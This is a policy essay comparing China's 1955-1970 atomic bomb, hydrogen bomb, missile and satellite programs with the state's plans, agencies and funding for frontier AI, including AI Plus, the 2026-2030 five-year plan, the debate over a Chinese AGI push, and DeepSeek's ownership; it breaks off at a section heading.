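# China's treatment of frontier AI compared with its nuclear and strategic-weapons programs

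## How China built its atomic bomb, missiles and first satellite

Between 1955 and 1970 the People's Republic of China built an atomic bomb, a hydrogen bomb, missiles able to carry nuclear warheads, and a satellite. Ministries, state institutes and the army did the work in secret, on orders from the leaders of the Communist Party. In 1999 the Chinese government gave these programs a common name, Two Bombs, One Satellite, and decorated 23 of the scientists behind them. The programs are the country's best-known case of the state concentrating people and materials on one strategic technology, which makes them an obvious comparison for its work on artificial intelligence. The question is whether the Chinese state has handled its most advanced AI in the same way, or whether it relies on plans, public money, regulation and military use of civilian technology, with private companies doing the work.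 The Xi Jinping era's slogan of a "new whole-nation system", which concentrates both state and market resources on chosen technologies, could describe either approach.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Some developers aim to go further and build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work that people can do. A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone who has them can run the model. A developer may publish the weights for anyone to download (an open release) or keep them on its own servers and sell use of the model over the internet (API access). Training and running models requires compute, meaning chips, data centers and electricity.

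International relations scholars say that leaders "securitize" an issue when they present it as a threat to national security to justify exceptional measures. China's leaders took such measures to build the atomic bomb, keeping the work secret and taking staff and factories from other ministries. The term also applies to the United States, which has acted on AI in the name of security.

### The decision of January 1955

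Mao Zedong wanted an atomic bomb even though he called it a "paper tiger" in August 1946. He believed that people decide wars, whatever the weapons, and he did not want his followers to fear American weapons. *Between Aid and Restriction* (Shen and Xia, 2012), a history drawn from Chinese and Russian archives, traces the Communist Party's interest in the bomb to those years, when its intelligence chief began recruiting Chinese rocket and nuclear scientists abroad. In early 1950 Stalin showed Mao a film of the first Soviet nuclear test and indicated that Soviet weapons could protect China, but Mao came away resolved to have his own. When Nikita Khrushchev, by then the Soviet party leader, visited Beijing in October 1954, Mao asked him for help. The request surprised Khrushchev, who advised Mao to spend the money on the economy and offered a small research reactor.

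By then China and the United States were close to war. On 3 September 1954 Chinese guns had opened fire on Jinmen, an island just off the coast that the rival Nationalist government on Taiwan still held. The United States backed the Nationalists and threatened China with nuclear attack. The China Project's *The story of China's first atomic bomb* treats that threat as critical to Mao's decision to pursue nuclear weapons. On 15 January 1955 Mao and other party leaders heard reports from the geology minister, Li Siguang, his deputy Liu Jie and the physicist Qian Sanqiang, and approved a nuclear weapons program under the code name 02. Mao told the meeting that with Soviet help they had to succeed, and that they could also succeed alone if they had enough people and resources.

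The American threat explains when China decided to build the bomb better than it explains why. Mao did not think an attack was near. *The Chinese developmental state during the Cold War* (Wang, 2015) quotes him telling Yugoslav journalists in January 1956 that peace might last ten years, and argues that national prestige played a key part. In May 1956 Mao told party leaders that China needed atomic bombs if it did not want others to bully it. A real threat and a wish for standing are hard to separate in this first case of securitization. Sources also disagree about the date of the decision. The Nautilus Institute's *Chinese Nuclear Strategic Policies 1958-1972* puts it in May 1958, but by then the program had a ministry, promises of Soviet aid and three years of work behind it.

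Two weeks after the January meeting, Premier Zhou Enlai explained the new field to the State Council, China's cabinet. In the excerpt published as *Address by Zhou Enlai at the Plenary Session of the Fourth Meeting* (1955), he said China would publicly welcome Soviet help with peaceful atomic energy and collect signatures against atomic weapons, by show of hands at village meetings if necessary, while keeping the work itself secret. Zhou wanted universities to steer students who were good in both science and politics into physics, and he wanted physicists moved from administrative posts back to research. China needed at least 300 to 500 specialists and did not have them. He also wanted about 80,000 people on the drilling crews of three ministries to learn to recognize uranium-bearing rock and to keep the locations of any finds secret.

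### Soviet help and its end

The two governments went on to sign six nuclear agreements that together covered nearly every step from prospecting for uranium to setting off a test explosion. The early ones dealt with peaceful uses. In the most important one, signed on 15 October 1957, the Soviet Union promised China a teaching model of an atomic bomb with its blueprints, equipment for enriching uranium, and the uranium gas to start the enrichment plant.

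Historians disagree about why Khrushchev made this promise. The China Project names *China Builds the Bomb* (1988), by John Wilson Lewis and Xue Litai, as the main English source on the program. Lewis and Xue believed that the Soviet Union needed Chinese uranium ore and pledged full-scale help to get it. Shen and Xia found evidence against this explanation in the Chinese foreign ministry's archive, where papers show that in July 1956 the Soviet side itself proposed withdrawing its investment from the Chinese mines. They think Khrushchev was repaying Mao for promptly backing him after rivals tried to remove him in June 1957.

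In December 1957 the Soviet Union also sent R-2 missiles and their equipment to the border on two trains with 60 cars in all. Soviet soldiers followed to teach the Chinese how to use the missiles, and 1,357 Chinese soldiers had completed the training by July 1958. The R-2 was based on the German V-2 and the Soviet army had already retired it, but Chinese engineers could learn from it.

The Chinese government meanwhile built an organization to use the help. In November 1956 it created a ministry for the nuclear industry with a nondescript name, the Third Ministry of Machine Building, which became the Second Ministry of Machine Building in February 1958. The ministry's Ninth Institute in Beijing designed weapons, and a base in the remote western province of Qinghai later took over much of that work and the manufacturing. A separate academy under the defense ministry developed missiles. Its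 director was Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist who had trained in the United States. Marshal Nie Rongzhen, a vice premier, headed both the bomb and the missile programs.

Soviet officials limited what they shared from the start. They let each specialist lecture only on the part of the 1951 Soviet bomb that he had worked on, and refused a proposal to share a more advanced design. Relations then worsened. In the summer of 1958 China shelled Jinmen again without consulting Moscow. During the fighting an American Sidewinder missile fell unexploded on Chinese soil, and Chinese officials kept it for months before giving it to the Soviets without its heat-seeking sensor. Khrushchev decided to withhold the bomb model, which by one Russian account was already under guard in sealed railcars. In a letter of 20 June 1959 the Soviet leadership gave a different reason, saying that news of such a delivery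 could wreck the test-ban talks with the United States and Britain.

By 23 August 1960 every Soviet specialist in the Chinese nuclear industry had gone home. Of the 30 industrial projects that the Soviet Union had promised to help build, nine were complete. Another nine had to shut down for lack of equipment and materials.

Historians disagree about how much Soviet help mattered. *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* argues that China did not depend on it, because the program was still on course for a test in 1964 or 1965 after the Soviets withdrew. Shen and Xia hold that China could not have tested a bomb in 1964 without the six agreements. The state of the factories in 1960 supports their view. The program was on course largely because Soviet help had come early, and the kind of bomb China built depended on which plant Soviet engineers had brought closest to completion.

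### One route and one committee

In July 1959 Zhou told the heads of the Second Ministry that China would build the bomb itself, from scratch, and spend eight years on it. Officials later gave the bomb the code name 596, after the year and month of the Soviet letter.

The explosive material for a bomb can be uranium-235, a rare isotope separated from natural uranium, or plutonium, which is made in a reactor. China had begun work on both. According to the official Chinese history of the nuclear industry, parts of which the Foreign Broadcast Information Service translated in *Selections From 'China Today'* (1988), the uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou, in the northwest, was basically complete when the Soviet engineers left. At the plutonium reactor, builders had only dug the pit and poured a concrete base. The ministry therefore put Lanzhou first and stopped construction on the plutonium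 line.

The Lanzhou plant enriched uranium by gaseous diffusion. Pumps forced uranium hexafluoride gas through membranes with very fine pores. Molecules containing the lighter uranium-235 passed through slightly more often, so the gas became a little richer in uranium-235 at each of many stages. The Soviet Union had promised the first supply of gas. Without that supply, two Chinese institutes improvised small production lines in 1960 while the proper conversion plant was still under construction, which people in the program called riding a donkey in search of a horse. In December 1961, workers at Lanzhou began trials of a fluorine treatment that the pipes needed before the plant could start. On 14 January 1964, the plant produced its first highly enriched uranium of the required quality.

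In a decision of 16 July, the Chinese Communist Party Central Committee (1961) gave the atomic program priority for staff and equipment. The Second Ministry was to receive 86 senior specialists in research and industrial technology, 14 directors and party secretaries from factories and mines, and 78 other officials, all before October. Xi'an Jiaotong University and an institute in Shanghai would train students for atomic work, and the ministry would have first claim on them when they graduated. The Third Ministry of Machine Building and the Electric Power Ministry each gave up a technical school, and the Coal Ministry gave up an experienced shaft-digging team. Planners were to assign several well-equipped instrument factories to the program and tell others to fill its orders first.

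The Health Ministry also had to hand over about 20 medical researchers and 30 senior physicians and set aside a Beijing hospital for the program's patients. The trade union federation had to give up a large sanatorium. Everything the Second Ministry shipped would travel as military freight, to keep it secret and on time. This one decision drew on seven other ministries, including the Commerce Ministry, which had to help with medical supplies. Popular totals for the whole program are much higher, but this document lists what each organization had to contribute.

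The Great Leap Forward, Mao's crash campaign of 1958 to 1960 to industrialize the countryside, had ended in famine, and in 1961 and 1962 senior officials disagreed over whether to continue with the bomb, the missiles and the satellite. The Nautilus Institute describes two camps in the leadership during these years. Mao's camp judged the nuclear program by ideological values, while that of Liu Shaoqi, the head of state, weighed costs against benefits. The dispute led to a narrower program. According to the official history, planners concentrated on the bomb and guided missiles and dropped the nuclear submarine from the construction plans, though some engineers kept designing its reactor.

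In November 1962 the leadership also set up the Central Special Committee to speed up work on the first bomb. *The short march to China's hydrogen bomb* (Zhang, 2024) lists its members as Zhou, who was director, seven vice premiers and seven ministers. This membership mattered because Zhou and the vice premiers could settle requests between ministries in one meeting, such as the Second Ministry asking the Coal Ministry for engineers.

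### How the hydrogen bomb got made

An atomic bomb splits heavy nuclei. A hydrogen bomb uses that explosion to fuse light ones, which releases far more energy. The nuclear powers closely guarded the principle behind it. In December 1960, the Second Ministry had assigned a small theory group to study the problem at a separate institute, so as not to distract the designers of the atomic bomb. Zhang's description of what followed is the most detailed account available of how the program's leaders and researchers interacted.

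On 3 February 1965 the ministry set a goal of testing a hydrogen bomb in 1968. The Central Special Committee approved it the next day at a meeting chaired by Zhou. The designers were to aim for a warhead of about one ton with the force of a million tons of TNT, small enough for a missile. Five months of calculation produced no workable design, and in July the ministry sent the committee a slower plan that began with a heavier bomb for aircraft.

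In late September the physicist Yu Min and more than 50 researchers gathered in Shanghai, where they ran a computer in shifts around the clock for almost a hundred days. The machine was so unreliable that the physicists checked its results by hand. Their assignment was to improve a known type of weapon, an atomic bomb boosted with layers of fusion fuel. Yu Min doubted that this type could ever become a true hydrogen bomb and kept looking for the general principle. A programmer accidentally entered twenty times too much fusion fuel, and the computer calculated a yield of three megatons. The mistake helped the group realize that the fuel had to be much denser. By early November Yu Min had a two-stage design, in which the energy of an atomic bomb compresses a separate charge of fusion fuel.

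The ministry then moved fast, and in December Liu Xiyao, the deputy minister, made the new design the main line of work and kept the old one as a backup. The program was not run purely by command from above. The leadership had set the deadline and provided the people and the machine, but the idea came from a scientist who had gone beyond his assignment.

China tested its first atomic bomb on 16 October 1964 at Lop Nor, a dried-up salt lake in the northwestern region of Xinjiang. On 27 October 1966 a missile carried a live nuclear warhead to its target, though Wang dates this test to 1967. China tested its first hydrogen device on 28 December 1966, deliberately limiting the yield to 122 kilotons. On 17 June 1967 a bomber dropped the full-size version, which yielded 3.3 megatons. The designers had moved that test up from October after one of their leaders guessed that France might test a hydrogen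 bomb first. No other nuclear power had gone from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb so quickly. A Chinese rocket put the country's first satellite, Dong Fang Hong I, into orbit on 24 April 1970.

Chinese designers seem to have come up with the decisive idea for the hydrogen bomb without foreign help. Zhang describes the whole bomb that way, but the designers had started from a Soviet model of the boosted bomb, and Soviet experts had helped design the plant for the fusion fuel in 1958. How the designers obtained the model is unknown.

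### Secrecy

The program hid its work behind code numbers such as 02, 596 and Plant 221. Secrecy also restricted its own scientists. When the hydrogen bomb theorists wanted to search old issues of the *New York Times* and *Pravda* for hints, they needed special permission from the Second Ministry, because ordinary readers could not see foreign newspapers. They drove the papers back from the Beijing library, reportedly in jeeps, but found only a sentence about Edward Teller's brilliant idea, which did not help them.

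Outsiders knew that a bomb was coming. *Business Week* ran an article titled "Red China Gets Ready to Fire Its A-Bomb" on 1 August 1964, eleven weeks before the test. An American satellite photographed the tower for the first hydrogen device twenty days before the explosion. But China's secrecy hid its method. Sixteen months after the first test, the American army engineer Barnett reasoned in *What Has Their Bomb Cost the Chinese?* (1966) that the Lanzhou plant could not have made enough material in time. He assumed that China had finished producing it with electromagnetic separators scattered among universities and laboratories, but the official Chinese history credits Lanzhou.

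After the test, the government announced that it had exploded an atomic bomb but kept secret how the bomb was made. Its statement, which UPI's *Mao's theory on atomic bomb* (1964) quoted the next day, repeated that the atom bomb was a paper tiger. Zhou wrote to foreign capitals on the day of the test to limit the diplomatic damage. Nicola Leveringhaus, a scholar of Chinese nuclear policy, notes in a short piece published with Zhang's article that Zhou wrote mainly to governments in Asia and Africa, many of which welcomed the news.

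### What it cost

The early American literature gives no reliable total for the program's cost, and Barnett doubted that even Chinese leaders knew the true figure. He listed the mines, plants and laboratories needed for a first bomb, priced each by its American equivalent, and arrived at $2.5 billion for 1957 to 1964, with running costs of $470 million a year and missiles not included. Other guesses he collected start at about $250 million. The political scientist Morton Halperin had put the program at roughly 2 percent of national product, which comes to $700 to $900 million if he meant 2 percent of a single year's product, or about $6.8 billion if he meant 2 percent of every year's.

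Barnett's total is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate, because his method has a known weakness and the total includes those electromagnetic separators. The CIA's *Costing Nuclear Programs* warns that the price at which American technicians could reproduce a foreign plant may have little to do with the working hours and materials foreign technicians need to build it in their own economy.

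His comparison with fertilizer is more informative than the dollar amount. China produced about 3.25 million tons of chemical fertilizer in 1964 and needed at least 14 million. Importing enough plants to meet that minimum, 38 in all, would have cost about $2.4 billion, nearly the same as his estimate for the bomb. The CIA similarly argued that money mattered less than the scientists, design engineers and high-quality machinery that the weapons program took from civilian industry, including fertilizer production. Zhou told foreign visitors in November 1964 that the nuclear effort had been an enormous burden. China had just come out of a famine, and the choice to put these resources into weapons helps explain why some of the leadership had wanted to stop.

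Estimates of the workforce are also uncertain. Barnett quotes a Taiwanese estimate of 1,800 scientists and engineers by the time of the first test. A former head of the Academy of Sciences' Institute of Physics told Shen that its staff of nuclear physicists grew from about 60 in mid-1957 to 6,000 by late 1959, a number so large that it must include people with very little training. Sources also disagree on the number of Soviet specialists. A former vice minister remembered more than 1,000, while Russian sources give 640. Tens of thousands of builders, including prisoners, worked at the test site.

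### What the heroic account leaves out

In 1956, China drew up a twelve-year plan, running to 1967, that covered rockets, computing, semiconductors and atomic energy, the last under the heading of peaceful uses. Wang shows that the plan came out of bargaining between people who did not trust each other. The standard Chinese account credits far-sighted leaders with drawing it up and patriotic scientists with carrying it out.

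Most of China's leading scientists had trained in the West, which made Mao suspicious of them. During the "Thought Remolding" campaign of 1951 and 1952, junior colleagues and students publicly denounced senior scholars. At the Shanghai branch of the Academy of Sciences, the campaign drove a senior chemist, his wife and two workers to suicide. Then the state decided to build a bomb and needed these scientists. In January 1956 Zhou declared that the great majority of intellectuals belonged to the working class. Mao agreed that the country could not do without them, but he did not call them trustworthy. Zhou favored experts, orderly planning and Soviet advice, while Mao preferred speed and mass mobilization.

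Hundreds of scientists spent months in a Beijing hotel turning proposals into a plan, under the rule that the tasks of the state should guide the scientific disciplines. Many objected because they feared for basic research, and with Zhou Enlai's support they won an extra item, Task 56, on theoretical problems in the natural sciences. Qian Xuesen successfully argued for putting missiles ahead of aircraft. He said that missiles place lower demands on materials because they fly only once, while aircraft have to fly repeatedly.

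The truce between the party and scientists was brief. In 1957 Mao invited criticism of the party, and hundreds of thousands of intellectuals, including many scientists, were then sent to labor camps or otherwise punished for offering it. Wang argues that the commitment to nuclear weapons was the only part of the 1956 consensus to survive the turmoil.

The Cultural Revolution, which Mao launched in May 1966, disrupted the weapons program. It delayed the hydrogen bomb's design, and Yu Min later thought the breakthrough might never have come if Liu Xiyao had hesitated a few months earlier. Work on the nuclear submarine, which had resumed in 1965, nearly stopped. After two years, the builders of its test reactor had completed little more than earthworks. It took a special letter from the military leadership in August 1967 and an order from Mao to the army in July 1968 to get the project moving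 again.

The Cultural Revolution harmed the programs' staff more than their schedules. Zhou had drawn up a list of people to protect, with Mao's approval, and it saved Qian Xuesen and a few others. In 1968 members of a rival faction beat to death Yao Tongbin, a specialist in missile materials. Zhao Jiuzhang, a founder of the satellite program, killed himself the same year. At the nuclear center in Qinghai, more than 4,000 staff had been persecuted by September 1971. More than 310 of them were permanently disabled, over 40 killed themselves and five were executed.

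Nearly all the leading figures had a foreign education, which persecutors often took as a sign of spying. Of the 23 scientists whom the government honored in 1999, 19 had studied abroad, 18 of them in Western Europe or North America. The Nuclear Museum recounts that Qian Sanqiang worked in Paris under Frédéric and Irène Joliot-Curie for over a decade before he returned in 1948. The 23 also included Yao and Zhao, who had died three decades earlier.

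### Six questions to carry over to AI

A government can tightly control some aspects of a technology and leave others alone. China controlled all of them in its nuclear program. Six questions distinguish these aspects.

1. Who commands? For the bomb, the party leadership set both the goals and the pace. When Liu Jie, by then the minister in charge, told Zhou in November 1964 that a hydrogen bomb might take three to five years, Zhou answered that five was too many. Mao found even three too slow.

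2. Who owns the work? The state owned every mine, plant and institute. It had nationalized private industry by the time the ministry opened in 1956, so nobody had a commercial stake in the result and nobody outside the state could refuse.

3. Who supplies the scarce input? That input was highly enriched uranium. After 1960 no foreign government would help China make it, no market sold it, and a single state plant produced it.

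4. Where may the experts go? They went where the state sent them. In his speech of January 1955 Zhou complained that officials had tried for a long time to bring one physicist from Zhejiang University to Beijing without success. Now, he said, they would have to order the transfer.

5. What may leave the country? Raw uranium could, at first: the accord of January 1955 let China sell the Soviet Union whatever ore it did not need itself. Designs and test data stayed secret.

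6. Who is the user? In August 1958 the Second Ministry proposed a policy of military use first and peaceful use second, and Zhou and the Central Committee approved it. The bomb had one customer, and that customer was also its owner.

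## Central plans for AI and who directs them

The Communist Party's leaders set the direction for AI, as they did for the atomic bomb, but their instructions now pass through more organizations. The Politburo, the party's top leadership body, announces priorities, and the State Council turns them into a plan. Ministries write action plans for their own fields, provinces and cities add targets and subsidies, and companies decide what to build. Officials at every level have room to interpret the central documents, which rarely name a product, a supplier or a budget.

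### The 2017 plan

In July 2017 the State Council issued the New Generation AI Development Plan, which aimed to make China the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. The science ministry coordinated the work, set up advisory committees and directed money to research and applications. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, describes how provinces and cities then competed to become national AI hubs. They wrote their own AI strategies, built research parks and offered subsidies to attract companies. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent also invested heavily, partly to follow government priorities and partly for commercial reasons.

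Chinese start-ups' share of the world's equity investment in AI rose from 11 percent in 2016 to 48 percent in 2017. The plan came out halfway through 2017, so it cannot explain much of that rise. Direct central funding was modest. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, puts spending on the AI "megaproject" of that period at $300 million, divided among dozens of small research projects. Chinese leaders at the time thought of AI mainly as a set of applications, such as facial recognition, speech recognition and factory automation. The plan made AI a national priority and gave local officials a reason to compete over it, but did not specify a particular system to build.

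### Which ministry leads

The science ministry led until about 2020. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, then became dominant because party leaders worried that recommendation algorithms and deepfakes would weaken their control over information. In November 2022 the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, which showed that Chinese developers had fallen behind. The Chinese economy was also weak, and the state's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, gained influence at the regulator's expense.

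Carnegie bases its case for this last shift partly on the order of signatures on the 2023 rules for generative AI. The planning agency signed second, after the internet regulator and ahead of five other bodies, and in the Chinese bureaucracy that order affects budgets and careers. Signature order is an indirect measure of power, but which agency leads matters to companies because the regulator's first concern is content and the planning agency's is growth.

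Carnegie explains these changes as a cycle in which leaders tighten control when they feel technologically strong and loosen it when they feel behind. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed about as well as the best American ones, while the economy remained weak. The cycle did not clearly predict what leaders would do in that situation, and Carnegie listed the key agency for the new period as "TBD". The nuclear program also involved many ministries, but the Central Special Committee ranked above them and could settle their disputes.

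### The new whole-nation system

The bomb program concentrated resources by taking them from other parts of the state. The "new" whole-nation system also uses companies. EUCLERA's English translation of the five-year plan, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, describes the tools for doing so, including "open competition for key projects", in which the government publishes a problem and teams apply to solve it. Planners also want to experiment with prizes and with subsidies paid after the work is done.

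The plan calls for companies to lead "innovation consortia" with universities and research institutes to work on technologies that a whole industry needs. It promises leading companies more freedom to choose the technical approach, pick their partners and distribute the money. For the bomb program, the Central Committee made such choices itself in its transfer orders of 1961.

Ben Murphy, a translator of Chinese policy documents at Georgetown University, sees this promise as a sign of trouble. Writing in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments on the plan, he notes that state universities and institutes produce a larger share of scientific breakthroughs in China than in the United States, and that companies often fail to use these breakthroughs. The previous five-year plan called only once for strengthening the role of companies in innovation, while the new one has a chapter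 on it. Murphy concludes from this that the problem has grown worse. He also says the plan lacks specifics, such as who decides which companies get scientific data from state projects.

The plan's strongest language, a promise of "unconventional measures", applies to chips, machine tools, high-end instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing, not AI. AI comes in the next section, among scientific frontiers such as quantum technology and biotechnology. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) presents the measures as support for AI leadership, but that support is indirect. The plan's list of AI tasks begins with high-performance AI chips and basic software, so AI developers would benefit from a campaign for those inputs.

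### AI Plus

On 25 April 2025 Xi told the Politburo that China should use the new whole-nation system to develop AI. On 3 June the leaders of the industry ministry met to set tasks for doing so. The minister, Li Lecheng, presented the meeting as a response to Xi's "important instructions", according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Accelerates State-Led AI Mobilization Under Xi’s ‘New National System’*. The tasks included expanding computing power, coordinating general and industry-specific models, using large models in factories and writing technical standards.

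In August the State Council issued its AI Plus plan, which promotes the use of AI in science, industry, consumption, public welfare and government, along with international cooperation. The State Council wants take-up of new intelligent devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user) to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. The AI Track's *China Announces Five-Year Plan Focused on AI and High-Tech Growth* describes the 2030 target as integration across the economy. By 2035 China is supposed to be an "intelligent economy" and an "intelligent society". These milestones are about use and don't require a model to reach a given level of ability, so a province can work toward them with any model that suits the task, including one it downloads for free.

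In January 2026 eight government departments issued a plan for AI in manufacturing. It calls for a guaranteed supply of core AI technologies by 2027 and the deployment of three to five general-purpose models, according to Science and Technology Daily's *China Sets Date for AI-Industry Integration* (2026). In February, less than ten months after Xi's speech, the head of the agency that supervises the central government's companies, Zhang Yuzhuo, said that these companies should be key providers of computing infrastructure for AI (Ren, 2026, *AI sector urged to better serve overall development*).

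Local governments began acting on AI Plus before they had the details. Until August 2025, it was still what Carnegie called a "policy meme", a slogan that conveyed what the leadership wanted without dividing up the work. The northeastern province of Liaoning had already announced that its AI industry, centered on Shenyang and Dalian, would reach 100 billion yuan by 2027. State companies and local governments, many of them deep in debt, were also rushing to adopt DeepSeek's models. Carnegie compares this with the aftermath of the 2017 plan, when the same kinds of officials bought and promoted AI to show that they were advancing the leadership's priorities.

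This eagerness can waste money. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China writes in the DigiChina forum that local governments raced to build data centers to meet their targets, often without considering the power supply or whether anyone needed the capacity. The central government is now trying to correct this, and its new five-year plan tells officials to coordinate where data centers go.

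### AI in the five-year plan

The plan, which the legislature passed in March 2026, mentions AI 52 times. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics counted six mentions in the previous plan, while The AI Track gives 11. On either count, AI has moved from one priority among many to a theme throughout the document.

The plan's chapters on AI cover computing power, algorithms and data, then the use of AI in the economy and government, then regulation. Planners want a national network for sharing computing power, large training datasets and better ways to evaluate models. They also plan feasibility studies for "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters. One clause encourages "actively exploring pathways towards general AI".

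The five-year plan sets numerical targets in other areas, such as building 500,000 base stations for an advanced form of 5G and raising nuclear power capacity to about 110 gigawatts. The AI chapters set no comparable targets for models or the computing power to train them. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society says that Chinese five-year plans have long since become high-level guidance, a description that fits the AI chapters better than the pages on power stations.

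The planning agency still speaks publicly for the plan on AI. At a press conference on 3 November 2026, it said that China led the world in the speed of AI development and the scale of AI use, and that it would expand AI Plus through 2030, according to People's Daily's *中国、AIの発展速度と応用規模で世界をリード* (2026).

### The Central Science and Technology Commission

The Central Science and Technology Commission is the body that most resembles the old Central Special Committee. The party created it in March 2023, during a large reorganization of party and government bodies, to oversee the drive for technological self-reliance. State media did not publicly identify its head, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, until 2024, according to the South China Morning Post's *China reveals Ding Xuexiang as head of Communist Party science and technology*. Ding also sits on the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's top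 leadership group, so he has the rank to settle arguments between ministers.

Less is known about what the commission does for AI. Ding spoke as its director at a national science conference in January 2026, where he called for more self-reliance and steady progress in science and technology, according to China Daily (2026). In April he gave a speech on AI at a conference in the southeastern city of Fuzhou. Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier stresses AI self-reliance, open cooperation* (2026) identifies him by his government and party posts. Digital Watch's *China pushes AI self-reliance while expanding global cooperation* reports that he said the AI sector must be able to withstand outside pressure and called for faster use of AI in the real economy.

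These speeches set priorities, but they do not show the commission assigning engineers, chips or deadlines to an AI project. It may do so in private, since it kept even its director's name out of the news for more than a year. But at a February 2026 meeting that Ding attended, Premier Li Qiang was still asking for better coordination of data, computing power and electricity, according to a summary published by China's State Council. He would have had less reason to ask if the commission already controlled these resources for AI.

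### Is China pursuing AGI?

Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, argues that AGI has become an explicit policy goal and a top-priority project. ChinaTalk reached nearly the opposite conclusion in early 2025, after staging a debate between a "believer" and a "skeptic" on whether China was racing toward AGI. It judged the skeptic's case stronger because there was "no moonshot AGI project, no centralized push".

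ChinaTalk asks whether leaders expect AI to surpass people at nearly all intellectual work within years and invest accordingly. Johnson looks for official documents that name general intelligence as an aim and connect it to state plans, so a government could meet his standard without meeting ChinaTalk's.

The skeptic and the believer also disagree about the term *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI, as opposed to a system that only recognizes faces. In spring 2023 the Politburo stressed developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which ChinaTalk calls the top leaders' first use of the term. A couple of months later, an article in People's Daily, the party's newspaper, explained it as AI that can do many tasks and said it was at an early stage. The skeptic takes this as the official meaning. The believer replies that the whole world was talking about AGI that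 spring and that the leaders must have discussed it.

Johnson starts earlier, with the 2017 plan, a long document that includes "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory" as one research topic. He then writes that policy in 2017 and 2018 did not use the term AGI, although the Chinese phrase he has just quoted contains it. He also says that Xi's speech to the Politburo in October 2018 "presupposed AGI ambitions" without using the term, which is an inference about what Xi meant.

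The best evidence that China is pursuing general AI comes from local programs. In 2020, the Beijing city government and two national ministries backed a new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence to build "general intelligent agents" with the core mental abilities of people. In 2023, the city published measures for exploring new paths to AGI, including brain-inspired systems and AI that controls a physical body. Anhui province adopted a three-year plan for general AI, and Shanghai followed in April 2025 with a program covering five kinds of general intelligence. One objection is that much of the fine print in such programs, including Beijing's measures, concerns health care, city management and self-driving cars, but those uses don't easily explain an institute for building agents with human mental abilities.

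Johnson's argument is weaker on the national plans of 2025. He says that AI Plus tied AGI to the milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035. The passages he quotes from it concern scientific models, AI agents, companies built around AI and new forms of public administration, and none of them contains the term "AGI". He connects them to AGI by treating advanced general models and AGI as the same goal.

The five-year plan, published after both analyses, supports a more limited version of his claim. Johanna Costigan, an editor of the DigiChina forum, points out that AGI gets one modest clause in the plan and does not appear in the government's 2026 work report, which sets priorities for the year. She concludes that officials consider it worth researching but not urgent. She overlooks a second passage, under brain science, where planners call for "a brain-inspired general intelligence system", which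 fits the local programs that Johnson describes. General intelligence is therefore an explicit research goal of the Chinese state, though the plan gives it far less space than the use of AI in industry and services.

ChinaTalk's verdict is now partly out of date, because China has begun a centralized push for computing power and data. ChinaTalk found no sign of a whole-nation effort to centralize resources, but within months Xi had called for that method in AI. Its skeptic dismissed an industry ministry program for AGI because the program's data centers were to have just 1,024 AI chips each. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *A massive Chinese AI infrastructure push may lock Nvidia and AMD out* that by June 2026 the government was planning a national computing grid costing about $295 billion. In October a new company, China National Data Group, opened near Beijing to develop data resources and support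 the country's AI ambitions, according to China Daily's *New data group to boost digital economy, AI* (2026).

ChinaTalk said it might change its mind if it saw the government or major investors "radically centralizing resources while changing their tone in public statements". Centralization of resources has begun, but the tone has changed much less. Ding and the planning agency still talk mostly about self-reliance and the use of AI. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) likewise describes officials intent on spreading AI through the domestic economy in forms they can monitor and steer. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes Chinese developers' different priorities to constraints on the industry as well as to government policy, so the emphasis on use may partly reflect a shortage of chips.

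Skeptics still have the better case on the narrower question of whether China's government is racing to build AGI. Public plans cannot rule out a secret one, since the twelve-year plan of 1956 listed atomic energy under peaceful uses while the bomb program was already under way. But a hidden AGI project would need a large share of the advanced chips that Chinese companies are already competing for, and those would be hard to divert unnoticed.

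### Who can assign people and factories

The Central Special Committee had one product to deliver at a time. The hydrogen bomb goal it approved in 1965 specified the warhead's weight and yield and the year of the test. No known AI body has issued an equivalent order, which would name a model, the abilities it must have, a date, and the laboratories and data centers that must contribute.

Some officials do have parts of that power. Zhang Yuzhuo's agency can instruct central state companies because the state owns them, but it mainly asked them for infrastructure and wider use of AI. The government can also give universities more student places for important projects and put national laboratories in charge of major research tasks. The five-year plan mentions a "special talent deployment mechanism for major tasks", which is the closest thing in it to the transfer orders of 1961. The mechanism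 appears in the section on chips, software and the other technologies that qualify for unconventional measures, and the plan does not explain how it works.

Analysts disagree about how far this power extends to private companies. Jamestown sees "unambiguous state integration" in the new whole-nation system, citing a 2025 plan that requires companies joining major state projects to contribute intellectual property to national pools and accept centralized arbitration. Charles Sun, a fellow at the Yale School of Management, writes in the DigiChina forum that the state "is not directing firms to build specific models or adopt particular chips". According to Sun, it makes its preferred choices cheaper, for example through a proposed 20 percent price advantage for domestic products when government buyers compare bids.

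Sun's description fits more of what the government has done. The obligations that Jamestown lists come with state projects, contracts and money, which a company can try to do without. Yu (2026), in *China's Approach to AI*, uses the term "managed pluralism", which covers both the variety of developers and the state's involvement in their affairs. Refusing still carries risks. During the 2020–2022 crackdown on technology companies, officials stopped the stock market listing of Ant Group, a financial company, at the last minute and fined Alibaba $2.8 billion. Company managers therefore have good reason to follow the government's priorities even without orders.

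## Who owns and pays for the labs: DeepSeek and state money

Most of the companies that build China's leading AI models are private. The best known is DeepSeek, whose founder, Liang Wenfeng, owns about two-thirds of it. State-linked investors first bought shares in the summer of 2026 and now hold roughly 5 percent. The Chinese state has several ways to influence a company without owning it, so DeepSeek could still be a private champion, a privately owned company that the state favors and steers as a national leader in its field.

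### How the state influences companies it does not own

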